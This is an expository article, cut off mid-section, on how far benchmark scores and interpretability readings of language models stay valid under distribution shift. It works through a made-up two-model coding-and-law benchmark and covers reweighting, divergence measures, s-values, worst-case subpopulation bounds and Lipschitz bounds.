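# How far benchmark results and interpretability readings hold when conditions change

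## What does it mean for a result to hold under new conditions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which researchers use to score machine-learning models. Interpretability researchers study the same models' activations (the numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer) and try to work out what they represent. Both groups run a model on a limited set of inputs, under one set-up, and then apply their conclusions more widely, for instance to next month's users, whose inputs will differ from those in the test. Statisticians call any such difference a distribution shift. The practical problem is to know which conclusions still hold after a shift, and how large the shift can get before they fail.

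A made-up result will serve as an example. A benchmark has 1,000 items, 60% on coding and 40% on law. On 12% of the items model A is right and model B wrong, on 8% B is right and A wrong, and on the other 80% they tie, both right or both wrong. A therefore leads by 4 points. That figure leaves out how the models do on each subject, so suppose the full record looks like this:

| | Items | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | A's score | B's score |
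|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 90 | 30 | 390 | 90 | 80% | 70% |
| Law | 400 | 30 | 50 | 210 | 110 | 60% | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 600 | 200 | 72% | 68% |

### What a score estimates

Behind the 1,000 items stands a larger pool: more coding and law questions of the same kind, in the same proportions, put to the models in the same way. This is the source distribution, P. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs and conditions to which somebody wants to apply the conclusion. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss under P is

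$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

and the benchmark supplies only the average loss over its items, $\hat R_P(f)$. For A that average is 0.28, which is the 72% score turned upside down. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for letting the average stand in for the expectation: the items are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

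Q appears nowhere in those conditions. The gap between the measured loss and the loss in use has two parts:

$$R_Q(f) - \hat R_P(f) = \underbrace{R_P(f) - \hat R_P(f)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{shift}}$$

Statistics handles sampling error well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", which is the same as P, and recommends comparing two models item by item. Each item scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 for a tie. These differences have a variance of about 0.198, so the standard error of A's lead is $\sqrt{0.198/1000}$, or 1.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points. With only the two overall scores, the standard error would be 2 points and the interval would just reach zero. Pairing helps because A and B tend to get the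 same items wrong.

Both calculations assume the items are independent. If the law questions came in batches about the same court case, the true error would be larger. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller's corrected standard error was about three times the naive one.

With 10,000 items and the same rates, the interval for A's lead would narrow to between 3.1 and 4.9 points, but 60% of the items would still be about coding. If A's future users mostly ask about law, the extra 9,000 items would only make the estimate of A's lead on the benchmark's mix of questions more precise, and its lead on those users' questions could be different.

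### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Shifts are usually named after the factor that changes. Below, $p$ refers to P and $q$ to Q.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $q(x)\neq p(x)$, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. Rewording is a clean example for language models. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), one language model proposes rephrasings of a benchmark problem, another discards any that change the correct answer, and a judge model grades the model under study on the rest. Because the correct answers are the same, only the phrasing can account for a change in score, assuming the helper models work correctly. The researchers checked this assumption by swapping in other helper models. A model may fail the original and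 solve the rephrasing, or the reverse.

Under label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, $q(y)\neq p(y)$, but inputs with a given answer look as they did before, $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. The motivating case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) is diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 90% of flu patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 1% of patients have flu, a patient with a cough has flu about 8% of the time. In an epidemic, when 20% of patients have flu, that rises to 69%. Flu patients cough as often as before, but $p(y\mid x)$ has changed. Anyone who assumed covariate shift, which holds $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, would therefore underestimate the chance that a coughing patient has flu.

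The relation between input and answer can also change by itself, which is called concept shift. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tests language models on survey questions that the public answers differently from year to year, so an answer that matched the population in one year no longer does in another. Sampling error can look like shift here too, because each year's answers come from a limited number of respondents. To measure this noise, the researchers drew two samples of 500 from the older year's answers and measured the distance between them, repeating this 200 times for each pair of years. The median distance was 0.016, even though there was no real change in opinion. They counted opinions as stable below 0.03, and every shift they classed as strong or very strong was larger than 95% of the distances that noise alone produced.

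Strict definitions of concept shift, such as the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), hold the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, fixed. Real changes usually alter the inputs too. A new tax code, for example, changes the right answers to old questions and also brings new questions.

Some restriction on the shift is unavoidable, though. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog". A nearly perfect classifier is now nearly always wrong, and no one could detect the change from the pictures alone. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally that any claim about performance under shift needs assumptions about the type and degree of shift.

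### New proportions and new inputs

Under covariate shift it is sometimes possible to compute the score under Q from the old items alone. Each item gets a weight equal to how much more often inputs like it occur in Q than in P:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Suppose coding falls from 60% of the inputs to 30%, and law rises from 40% to 70%. Coding items get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and law items 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Using the same test items, A's score becomes 66% and B's 66.5%, so B overtakes A.

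If the new users also ask about medicine, the weight for those questions would be a positive number divided by zero, because the benchmark had no medical items. Medicine lies outside the support of P, the set of inputs to which P gives some probability, so no reweighting of the coding and law items yields a score for it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift also has no definite value once the supports differ. That measure is an average difference between the two distributions in $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and answer. A distribution fixes this relation only where it puts some probability, so outside the support of P, $p(y\mid x)$ can take any value without contradicting P.

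Inputs that are inside the support but rare fall between these cases. If law had made up 1% of the benchmark but half of Q, each of the ten law items would count fifty times, and the sampling error would increase as a result.

For free text, whether an input falls within the support of P also depends on how we describe the inputs. Few users will type a benchmark item word for word, so if we compare exact strings, nearly all of Q is outside the support of P. If we group inputs by subject, such as "coding" or "law", all of Q may be inside it. Reweighting by subject assumes that accuracy within each subject stays the same. That assumption could fail if the law questions shifted from contract law to tax law, even if each subject's share of the questions stayed the same.

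### How far apart are P and Q?

Measuring the size of a shift requires a divergence, which is a number for how far two distributions differ. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten. Three matter most here, and the drop from 60% to 30% coding can illustrate each.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs $S$:

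$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_S |P(S)-Q(S)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

In the example it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It runs from 0 to 1, although some authors use twice this number.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the reweighting factor:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Here the divergence is 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 1.75, or about 0.18. Exchanging P and Q changes the result to 0.19. The divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an input outside the support of P.

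Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn P into Q:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{J}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim J}\,[d(X,X')]$$

where $J$ ranges over all ways of pairing inputs from P with inputs from Q. In the example 0.3 of the probability has to move from coding to law, so the distance is 0.3 times $d(\text{coding},\text{law})$. Somebody has to choose $d$ first, and for text there is no obvious choice.

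Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can give very different values for the same change. If P contains no medical inputs, and 1% of the new inputs are medical while the rest are unchanged, total variation is only 0.01 but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is infinite. If every item is reworded so that no exact string survives, total variation is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance stays small as long as $d$ puts a sentence close to its paraphrase. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example of the opposite case, in which all inputs start at zero and one in $n$ moves to the point $n$. As $n$ grows, total variation shrinks towards zero, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1 because the few inputs that move go so far. A claim that a result holds "within 0.1 of P" is therefore incomplete without the name of the distance.

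Wasserstein distance can also avoid the support problem because it pairs inputs with their neighbours. Chen and Xia use a smoothed version of it to match each new input mostly with nearby old ones, and compare the answers within each pair. This comparison is defined even where the supports differ.

### Which conclusion, over which range

"The result holds" is ambiguous until someone says which result. The range of validity of a conclusion is the set of target distributions under which it remains true within a stated tolerance. Keep accuracy within each subject fixed, and let $w$ be the share of coding in Q. In percentage points, A scores $60+20w$, B scores $65+5w$, and A's lead is $15w-5$. Conclusions from the same 1,000 items then hold over different ranges:

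| Conclusion | Coding share for which it stays true |
|---|---|
| A scores 72%, within 2 points | 50% to 70% |
| A passes a 70% mark | 50% or more |
| A passes a 65% mark | 25% or more |
| A beats B | more than 33% |

At 40% coding, A still beats B by a point, but its score falls to 68%, below the 70% mark. At 30% coding, A still clears the 65% mark but loses to B. So either the ranking or the pass can fail first, depending on where the mark is set. The direction of the shift also matters. More coding preserves the ranking and both passes, but the claim that A scores 72% fails whether the share of coding rises or falls. The nearest mix that eliminates A's lead is one-third coding, at a total variation distance of 0.27. The s-value similarly measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily a shift can change the sign of a result.

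The edges of this range are also estimates. The law score rests on 400 items, and the 95% interval for B's lead there runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Across that interval, the coding share at which the ranking flips varies from 6% to 48%, even if we treat A's lead on coding as exact. A shift that appears to be well inside the range may therefore be enough to change the ranking.

A claim about a mechanism has a different kind of range. Suppose the claim is that A does better on coding because it traces the values of variables through a program, whereas B matches the program to familiar exercises. Whether this is true doesn't depend on $w$. A might instead be matching programs to a larger stock of exercises. That account could fit all 600 coding scores equally well and still predict a collapse on unfamiliar programs. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) state the general point formally in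 *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If two accounts of something hidden imply the same distribution of observations, even knowing that distribution exactly can't show which is right, so more data of the same kind won't help. Telling them apart requires a different kind of observation, such as tests on programs for which the two accounts predict different answers. The mechanism could also persist while the score falls, if A still traced variables in much longer programs but made too many mistakes in doing so.

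Freiesleben and Zezulka use "generalization" for the inference from test items to P. They distinguish this from inferences to other benchmarks or to a broader ability, each of which needs its own validity argument.

### Readings of a model's internals

Looking inside a model can provide evidence about its mechanisms, but a reading (whatever an interpretability method reports about a model's internals) also depends on a sample of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, and it needs inputs labelled for that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and the features it learns depend on the text that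 produced the activations. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers believe carries out a given behaviour. To find one, they choose a task and a dataset, swap activations between matched prompts, and keep the components whose swap changes the answer. Swapping between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" can reveal components that separate Paris from Rome, but it gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

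The input distribution P is part of what an interpretability method explains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the object of an explanation as the network together with a distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour of interest. Changing the distribution changes what is being explained, even if the network's weights stay the same. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives an example from an early language model, using the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer. In one dataset, these sentences suggested a single simple concept. In other datasets they suggested different concepts, and in a collection of books they suggested yet another.

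A good benchmark score does not assure that interpretations of a model will hold under new conditions. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) made small random changes to data and algorithms and compared how far predictions and interpretations moved. The interpretations from popular methods were often unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. Their stability was not associated with the model's accuracy.

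## How much can the mix of inputs change before a benchmark conclusion fails?

In the made-up benchmark, model A leads model B as long as coding makes up more than a third of the questions. This threshold assumes that only the shares of the two subjects change. New users might also submit longer programs, more trick questions, or more of whatever B is good at. If these changes only reweight kinds of input that the benchmark already contains, Q stays inside the support of P, and the results on the 1,000 items are enough to estimate how much the mix can change before A loses its lead.

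### The smallest shift that erases a lead

Let $Z$ be the item-by-item difference between the models (+1, −1 or 0) from the paired comparison. Its mean under P is A's lead, 0.04. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, look for the distribution closest to P in KL divergence under which such a mean is zero. They then convert the divergence to a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sup_{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_Q[Z]=0} \exp\{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\}$$

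A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can erase the lead, and 0 means that no reweighting can.

A search over all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a search over a single number. Take any Q under which the mean is zero, and any number $t$. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{tZ}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\ln\frac{p}{q} + tZ\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

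where the term $tZ$ drops out because its mean under Q is zero. So $\exp\{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\}$ can never exceed $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tZ}]$, whatever $t$ is. The two sides are equal when $q$ is proportional to $p\,e^{tZ}$. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. The tilted distribution has mean zero exactly where the slope of $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tZ}]$ in $t$ is zero, which is at its minimum. Hence

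$$s = \min_t\, \mathbb{E}_P[e^{tZ}]$$

For A and B the function to minimise is $0.80 + 0.12e^{t} + 0.08e^{-t}$. The minimum lies at $e^t = \sqrt{0.08/0.12} \approx 0.82$, and there

$$s = 0.80 + 2\sqrt{0.12\times 0.08} \approx 0.996$$

which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.004. In the tilted mix, each item that only A gets right counts 0.82 times, each item that only B gets right counts 1.23 times, and ties count almost as before. Both kinds of win then make up 9.8% of the total, and the lead is gone.

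The lead is nonetheless statistically significant, at 2.8 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.005). With 10,000 items and the same rates, it would be 9 standard errors from zero and the p-value would fall below $10^{-18}$, but $s$ would still be 0.996. Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that if $Z$ has a small mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $s \approx e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$. The KL divergence needed to erase the lead is therefore about $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$, which does not depend on the number of items, $n$. In terms of the usual test statistic $z = \mu\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, the same divergence is $z^2/2n$. A lead that only just reaches significance, at $z = 1.96$, disappears at a divergence of about $1.9/n$, so the larger the benchmark, the smaller the change in inputs that can erase a barely significant lead.

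Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values of $s$ above 0.6 as a warning. This threshold is close to useless for comparing two models, because $s$ is never lower than the share of items on which they tie. Any pair that ties on more than 60% of the items will trigger the warning, even if one model wins every remaining item. The two authors also say that a threshold should depend on how much shift one expects, and they see the s-value mainly as a way to rank conclusions by stability.

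The first illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. A straight-line fit has the same slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002) in all four, but the s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the second set the points lie on a curve, so the slope depends heavily on where along the curve the data fall. In the fourth set, ten of the eleven points share one $x$, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. No reweighting of these points makes the slope zero, so the s-value is 0, which indicates perfect stability, even though one new observation far from the others could change the slope completely.

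### Limiting what may change

The tilt that erases A's lead selects items by who got them right. No population of users does that on purpose. They change what they ask about, and the lead changes as a side effect. The directional s-value builds this in. Choose some description $G$ of each item, such as its subject, and let only the distribution of $G$ change while everything else stays as it was within each value of $G$. The same argument as before then applies to the group averages:

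$$s_G = \min_t\, \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}_P[Z\mid G]}\right]$$

If $G$ is the subject, A and B tie when coding makes up one-third of the items. That mix has a KL divergence of 0.14 from P, so $s_G$ is 0.87. Suppose a third model, C, also scores 68% overall and loses to A by 120 items to 80, but A leads C by 8 points on coding and trails it by 2 on law. Against B, A led by 10 on coding and trailed by 5 on law. Coding must now fall from 60% to 20% of the items before A loses its lead, and $s_G$ is 0.72. The overall lead, the p-value and the general s-value are identical for B and C, but if only the subject mix changes, A's lead over C survives a larger shift. If A had led by 4 points in both subjects, $s_G$ would be 0, because no mix of the two could reverse the order.

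So the choice of $G$ decides the answer. Suppose the coding items divide evenly into debugging, where A leads B by 25 points, and writing new programs, where A trails by 5. The benchmark results are the same as before, but there are now three shares that can move instead of two:

| What may change | Nearest mix in which A and B tie | s-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of coding and law | Coding falls from 60% to 33% | 0.87 |
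| Shares of debugging, new programs and law | Debugging falls from 30% to 17% | 0.95 |
| The weight of every item | Items only A gets right fall from 12% to 9.8% | 0.996 |

A finer description can only raise the s-value, since every shift that was possible before is still possible. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to describe items coarsely to get a reassuring number. It is also easy to describe them too finely. If someone divides 1,000 items into 200 groups of five, the group averages will differ a good deal by luck alone, and counting those chance differences as real will make the s-value too high.

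Calculating the directional s-value for several characteristics in turn shows which ones to check in the target population. Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply it to a 1970s field experiment in which an employment programme raised participants' later earnings by an estimated $820. A fairly small shift in age, education or previous earnings could reverse the sign of that effect. When they estimated the effect separately in two parts of the data that differed in such traits, the estimates had opposite signs, +$1,637 and −$848. Each has a standard error of around $660, so part of the gap is noise.

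### The worst score within a given distance

The question can also run the other way. Instead of asking how far Q must move before a conclusion fails, fix the distance and ask how bad the score could get. At a total variation distance of $\delta$, the worst case moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from inputs the model gets right to inputs it gets wrong. For a loss between 0 and 1, therefore,

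$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

A model with 10% errors can reach 15% at a total variation distance of 0.05.

For KL divergence, the inequality behind the s-value supplies the bound. Replace $Z$ with the loss, keep the term that earlier dropped out, and rearrange. This gives the dual formula for the worst loss within a radius $\rho$:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho} R_Q(f) = \inf_{t>0}\, \frac{\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{t\ell}] + \rho}{t}$$

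Exponential tilting again produces the worst Q, this time by putting more weight on inputs with high loss. At $\rho = 0.05$, a 10% error rate can rise to about 20.7%. Each wrong answer then counts 2.07 times as much as in the original mix, and each right answer 0.88 times as much.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, complain that people choose such distances for mathematical convenience and that the resulting shifts are hard to interpret. They propose a radius that a non-statistician can understand, which is the smallest share of the source population, $\alpha$, that the new population may represent. Q is allowed if P is a mixture in which Q makes up at least $\alpha$. As with the directional s-value, the analyst first chooses the attributes along which subpopulations may differ. The worst case is the average loss over the fraction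 $\alpha$ of the population with the highest expected loss given those attributes. Finance uses the same quantity, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the risk of a portfolio.

Model A's error is 20% on coding and 40% on law. If subpopulations may differ only in subject, the worst half of the benchmark consists of all the law questions plus a sixth of the coding questions, and A's error there is 36%. If they may differ in any way, the worst half contains all 280 items that A got wrong, and the error is 56%. One can also set the highest acceptable error and solve for $\alpha$. With a limit of 35% and only the subject mix free to vary, $\alpha$ is about 0.53, so A stays within the limit on every mix that could be a subpopulation of about 53% or more of the benchmark. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness.

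One suggested way to choose $\alpha$ is to start from a group that ought to be protected. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of all patients. Setting $\alpha$ at 5% covers that group and every other group of its size, including those nobody thought to list. In the same data, a dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either trait alone, so checking one trait at a time would have missed the worst cases.

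A radius of 0.05 means very different things under the three definitions. The last column here allows Q to be any subpopulation of at least 95% of P, which amounts to removing up to 5% of the inputs:

| Error under P | Worst at total variation 0.05 | Worst at KL 0.05 | Worst after removing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 15% | 20.7% | 10.5% |
| 28% (model A) | 33% | 42.8% | 29.5% |

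The first row differs because total variation allows a few inputs from outside the support of P, and the other two definitions don't. (Wasserstein distance also allows them, and leads to its own bounds.) The zeros in that row also assume a true error rate of zero, which no finite test can establish. A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 items could still have a true error rate of 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. When failures are that rare, a modest reweighting of the inputs can multiply their rate by ten. For example, a shift with a KL divergence of 0.05 could raise it from 0.3% to 3.3%.

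### How uneven real benchmarks are

This matters only if models perform unevenly within a benchmark and real mixes differ. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample from any particular use. They found that results on different prompts are correlated, and that accounting for this can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

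Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured the unevenness on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models from five families. They grouped a benchmark's items by how similar a model's predicted answers to them are, which gave between 2 and 20 subdomains. They then calculated a score called Harmony. For a subdomain with share $w_i$ and accuracy $a_i$, where the overall accuracy is $\mu$,

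$$m_i \propto w_i \exp\!\left\{-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right\}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^k m_i \ln m_i$$

with the $m_i$ scaled to add up to 1. $H$ is 1 when every subdomain has the same size and the same accuracy, and it falls towards 0 when a few subdomains dominate. The width $b$ is proportional to the typical spread of the accuracies, with a floor of 2 percentage points.

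Average Harmony varied substantially between benchmarks. Within MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the Qwen3 models averaged 0.85 on college biology and 0.75 on college physics. In biology, a model with a higher overall score also did better in every subdomain, with one exception. In physics, the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower overall than the 14-billion-parameter model (58.8% to 69.6%) but higher on special relativity (71.4% to 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% to 66.7%). These subdomain scores are consistent with 5 versus 4 correct answers out of 7 in special relativity and 5 versus 4 out of 6 in electromagnetism, so each reversal may come from a single question.

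Harmony is an unreliable measure of how far a score can move. Because $b$ grows with the spread, model A (80% and 60%) and model B (70% and 65%) both have a harmony of 0.90, although a change in the mix of subjects can move A's score four times as far. A model that scores 72% in both subjects of a benchmark that is 90% coding has a harmony of only 0.47 because the subjects differ in size, but no change in their shares could move its score.

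A pruning experiment in the same paper provides more direct evidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed between 5% and 50% of the items, choosing ones that closely resembled others, so that crowded subdomains shrank. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the yes/no reading test BoolQ, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony, such as the biomedical test PubMedQA. They had pruned the low-Harmony benchmarks more heavily, which alone could have produced this result, but the pattern remained when they pruned all the benchmarks at the same rate.

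Developers use both MMLU and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, to summarise general ability, but the two differ widely in subject mix. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a system that labels 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. The humanities and social sciences account for more than half of MMLU but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena prompts. That gap alone implies a total variation distance of at least 0.24 and a KL divergence of at least 0.12. A KL divergence of 0.12 corresponds to an s-value of about 0.88, which is a far better yardstick than 0.6. A difference of this size is nearly enough to erase A's lead over B if it favours B.

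The researchers also tested 15 open-weight models on items from this pool. In English, 29.5% of all pairs of models ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. The researchers then drew test sets of 1,000 items 100 times, using four subject mixes, two of them copied from Chatbot Arena and MixEval, another general benchmark. A typical model's average accuracy differed by 3.4 points between the most and least favourable mix in English, and by 5 points in Korean. Those changes are moderate, but they are more than enough to reorder close competitors, since the median gap among pairs of models within 5 points of each other overall was only 1.2 points.

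Matching the subjects does not settle the order of close competitors either. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for items that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of equal ability. Within each combination of subject and difficulty they kept the half of the items with the least favouritism, and weighted them so that each combination kept its original share. To avoid circularity, they chose the items with one set of developers' models and scored another set. Overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had been within one point of each other were another matter:

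| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed, low-favouritism items | Near-ties reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random items came from the same combinations of subject and difficulty, in the same numbers, so the last column shows the effect of halving the test alone. On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of items caused many more reversals than halving did. A directional s-value based on subject and difficulty would have registered no shift, because neither distribution changed. The experiment shows that the order of near-tied models depends on more than subject and difficulty. But Zheng and Yang picked the non-random items specifically to remove differences between families, so the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary users'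 questions would reverse that order.

The most fragile result comes from Chatbot Arena. Its rankings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)})$. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top of the ranking. Because trying every subset would take too long, they used a linear formula to approximate each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the model again to check whether the order had changed. The method can miss a vulnerable ranking, but the reversals it reports are real. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first, so that lead has an s-value of at least 0.99997 in the terms used above. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set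 of comparisons, were notably more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully written prompts.

### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

One objection to the worst case is that it will never occur. It assumes an opponent who knows every result and removes exactly the votes that most support the leader, but real users don't choose their questions to make model A lose.

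If item $i$ gets weight $1+\varepsilon_i$, the KL divergence is roughly half the average of $\varepsilon_i^2$, and the lead changes by the average of $\varepsilon_i Z_i$. The lead changes most when the weight changes are perfectly correlated with the results. If they vary independently of the results, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. For A and B, a divergence of 0.004 is enough to remove the whole 4-point lead if the correlation is perfect, but it would typically move the lead by about 0.13 points if the weight changes were random across 1,000 items.

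Real shifts fall somewhere in between, because questions arrive in groups. When a law firm signs up, the 400 law items all gain weight and the 600 coding items all lose it, so the changes within each group don't cancel out. The dispute is therefore about how many groups there are and how far the weight of each can shift. Directional limits are a way to answer that from data. Suppose a company's logs show that the coding share of its users' questions stayed between 45% and 70% over the past year. At every mix in that range, A stays ahead of B, by 1.75 to 5.5 points.

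That calculation still assumes that results within each subject stay fixed, and there is good evidence against relying on this assumption. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, 680 studies at 65 sites in all. They tried to predict each site's result from another site's data. Prediction intervals captured the real result less often than they should have, both when they ignored shift and when they adjusted for differences in participants' age, gender, education and other recorded traits. Worst-case intervals captured it often enough when the researchers used the data to set the size of the worst case, but they were too wide to be of much use.

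They also found a pattern that could replace the worst-case assumption. On a suitable standardised scale, outcomes among people with the same recorded traits often shifted less than the traits did. The shift in traits can be measured before anyone has results from the new site, so it can serve as a limit on the shift in outcomes. Intervals built on that assumption were reliable and much shorter than the worst-case ones. Applied to benchmarks, this would mean measuring how far the mix of subjects has shifted and allowing performance within each subject to shift by up to a comparable amount. That would leave little margin for A's lead over B, because at 45% coding, a fall of 2 points in A's lead within both subjects would put B ahead.

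Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like their own, where each laboratory tried to copy the original study and the differences came from many small accidents. They say the regularity may fail when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged participants. Opening a chatbot to a new profession is the same kind of change, so last year's logs are a poor guide to the size of the shift.

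In that situation, specifying Q directly makes more sense than drawing a radius around P. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* did this for a planned English legal chatbot by selecting items that combined legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers. Of the 15 models tested, Qwen3-Next-80B did best on a general test set balanced by subject, but Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the same family, did best on the legal set.

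## What can be guaranteed for inputs unlike any that were tested?

Choosing items to match Q works only if the pool contains the kinds of items found in Q. Suppose a fifth of the questions from model A's new users are about medicine, which the made-up benchmark left out, and the rest have the same mix as before. The KL divergence is infinite, so the worst-case bounds based on reweighting don't apply, and the total variation bound allows any result on the medical questions. A gets 28% of the old kinds of question wrong and could get anywhere from none to all of the medical ones wrong, so its overall error is between 22.4% and 42.4%. Its lead over B could be anything from −16.8 to 23.2 points.

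Narrowing these ranges requires an assumption that links untested inputs to tested ones. Theorists have worked out two such assumptions in detail. One is that the loss changes gradually between nearby inputs. The other is that the model belongs to a limited family that includes at least one model that does well on both the old and the new inputs.

### If the loss changes gradually

Let $g(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$, and suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so that $|g(x')-g(x)| \le L\,d(x,x')$. The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. Under covariate shift, $g$ is the same function for P and Q. Now pair inputs $X$ from P with inputs $X'$ from Q, using any pairing $J$ that respects both distributions:

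$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_J[g(X')-g(X)] \le L\,\mathbb{E}_J[d(X,X')]$$

This holds for every pairing, so it also holds for the one with the smallest average distance, which is the Wasserstein distance. Therefore

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L\,W(P,Q)$$

For example, suppose a model fails on 10% of the programs in a benchmark, which are up to 100 lines long. Suppose also that its failure rate depends only on length and rises by at most 0.2 percentage points per line. New users submit programs that are all 20 lines longer, so some are longer than any in the benchmark. The Wasserstein distance is 20 lines, so the failure rate is at most 10 + 20 × 0.2 = 14%. At a distance of 450 lines, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. It can also be loose at short distances. If 1% of the programs grow by 2,000 lines and the others stay the same, the distance is still 20 lines and the bound 14%, although the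 true rate can't exceed 11%.

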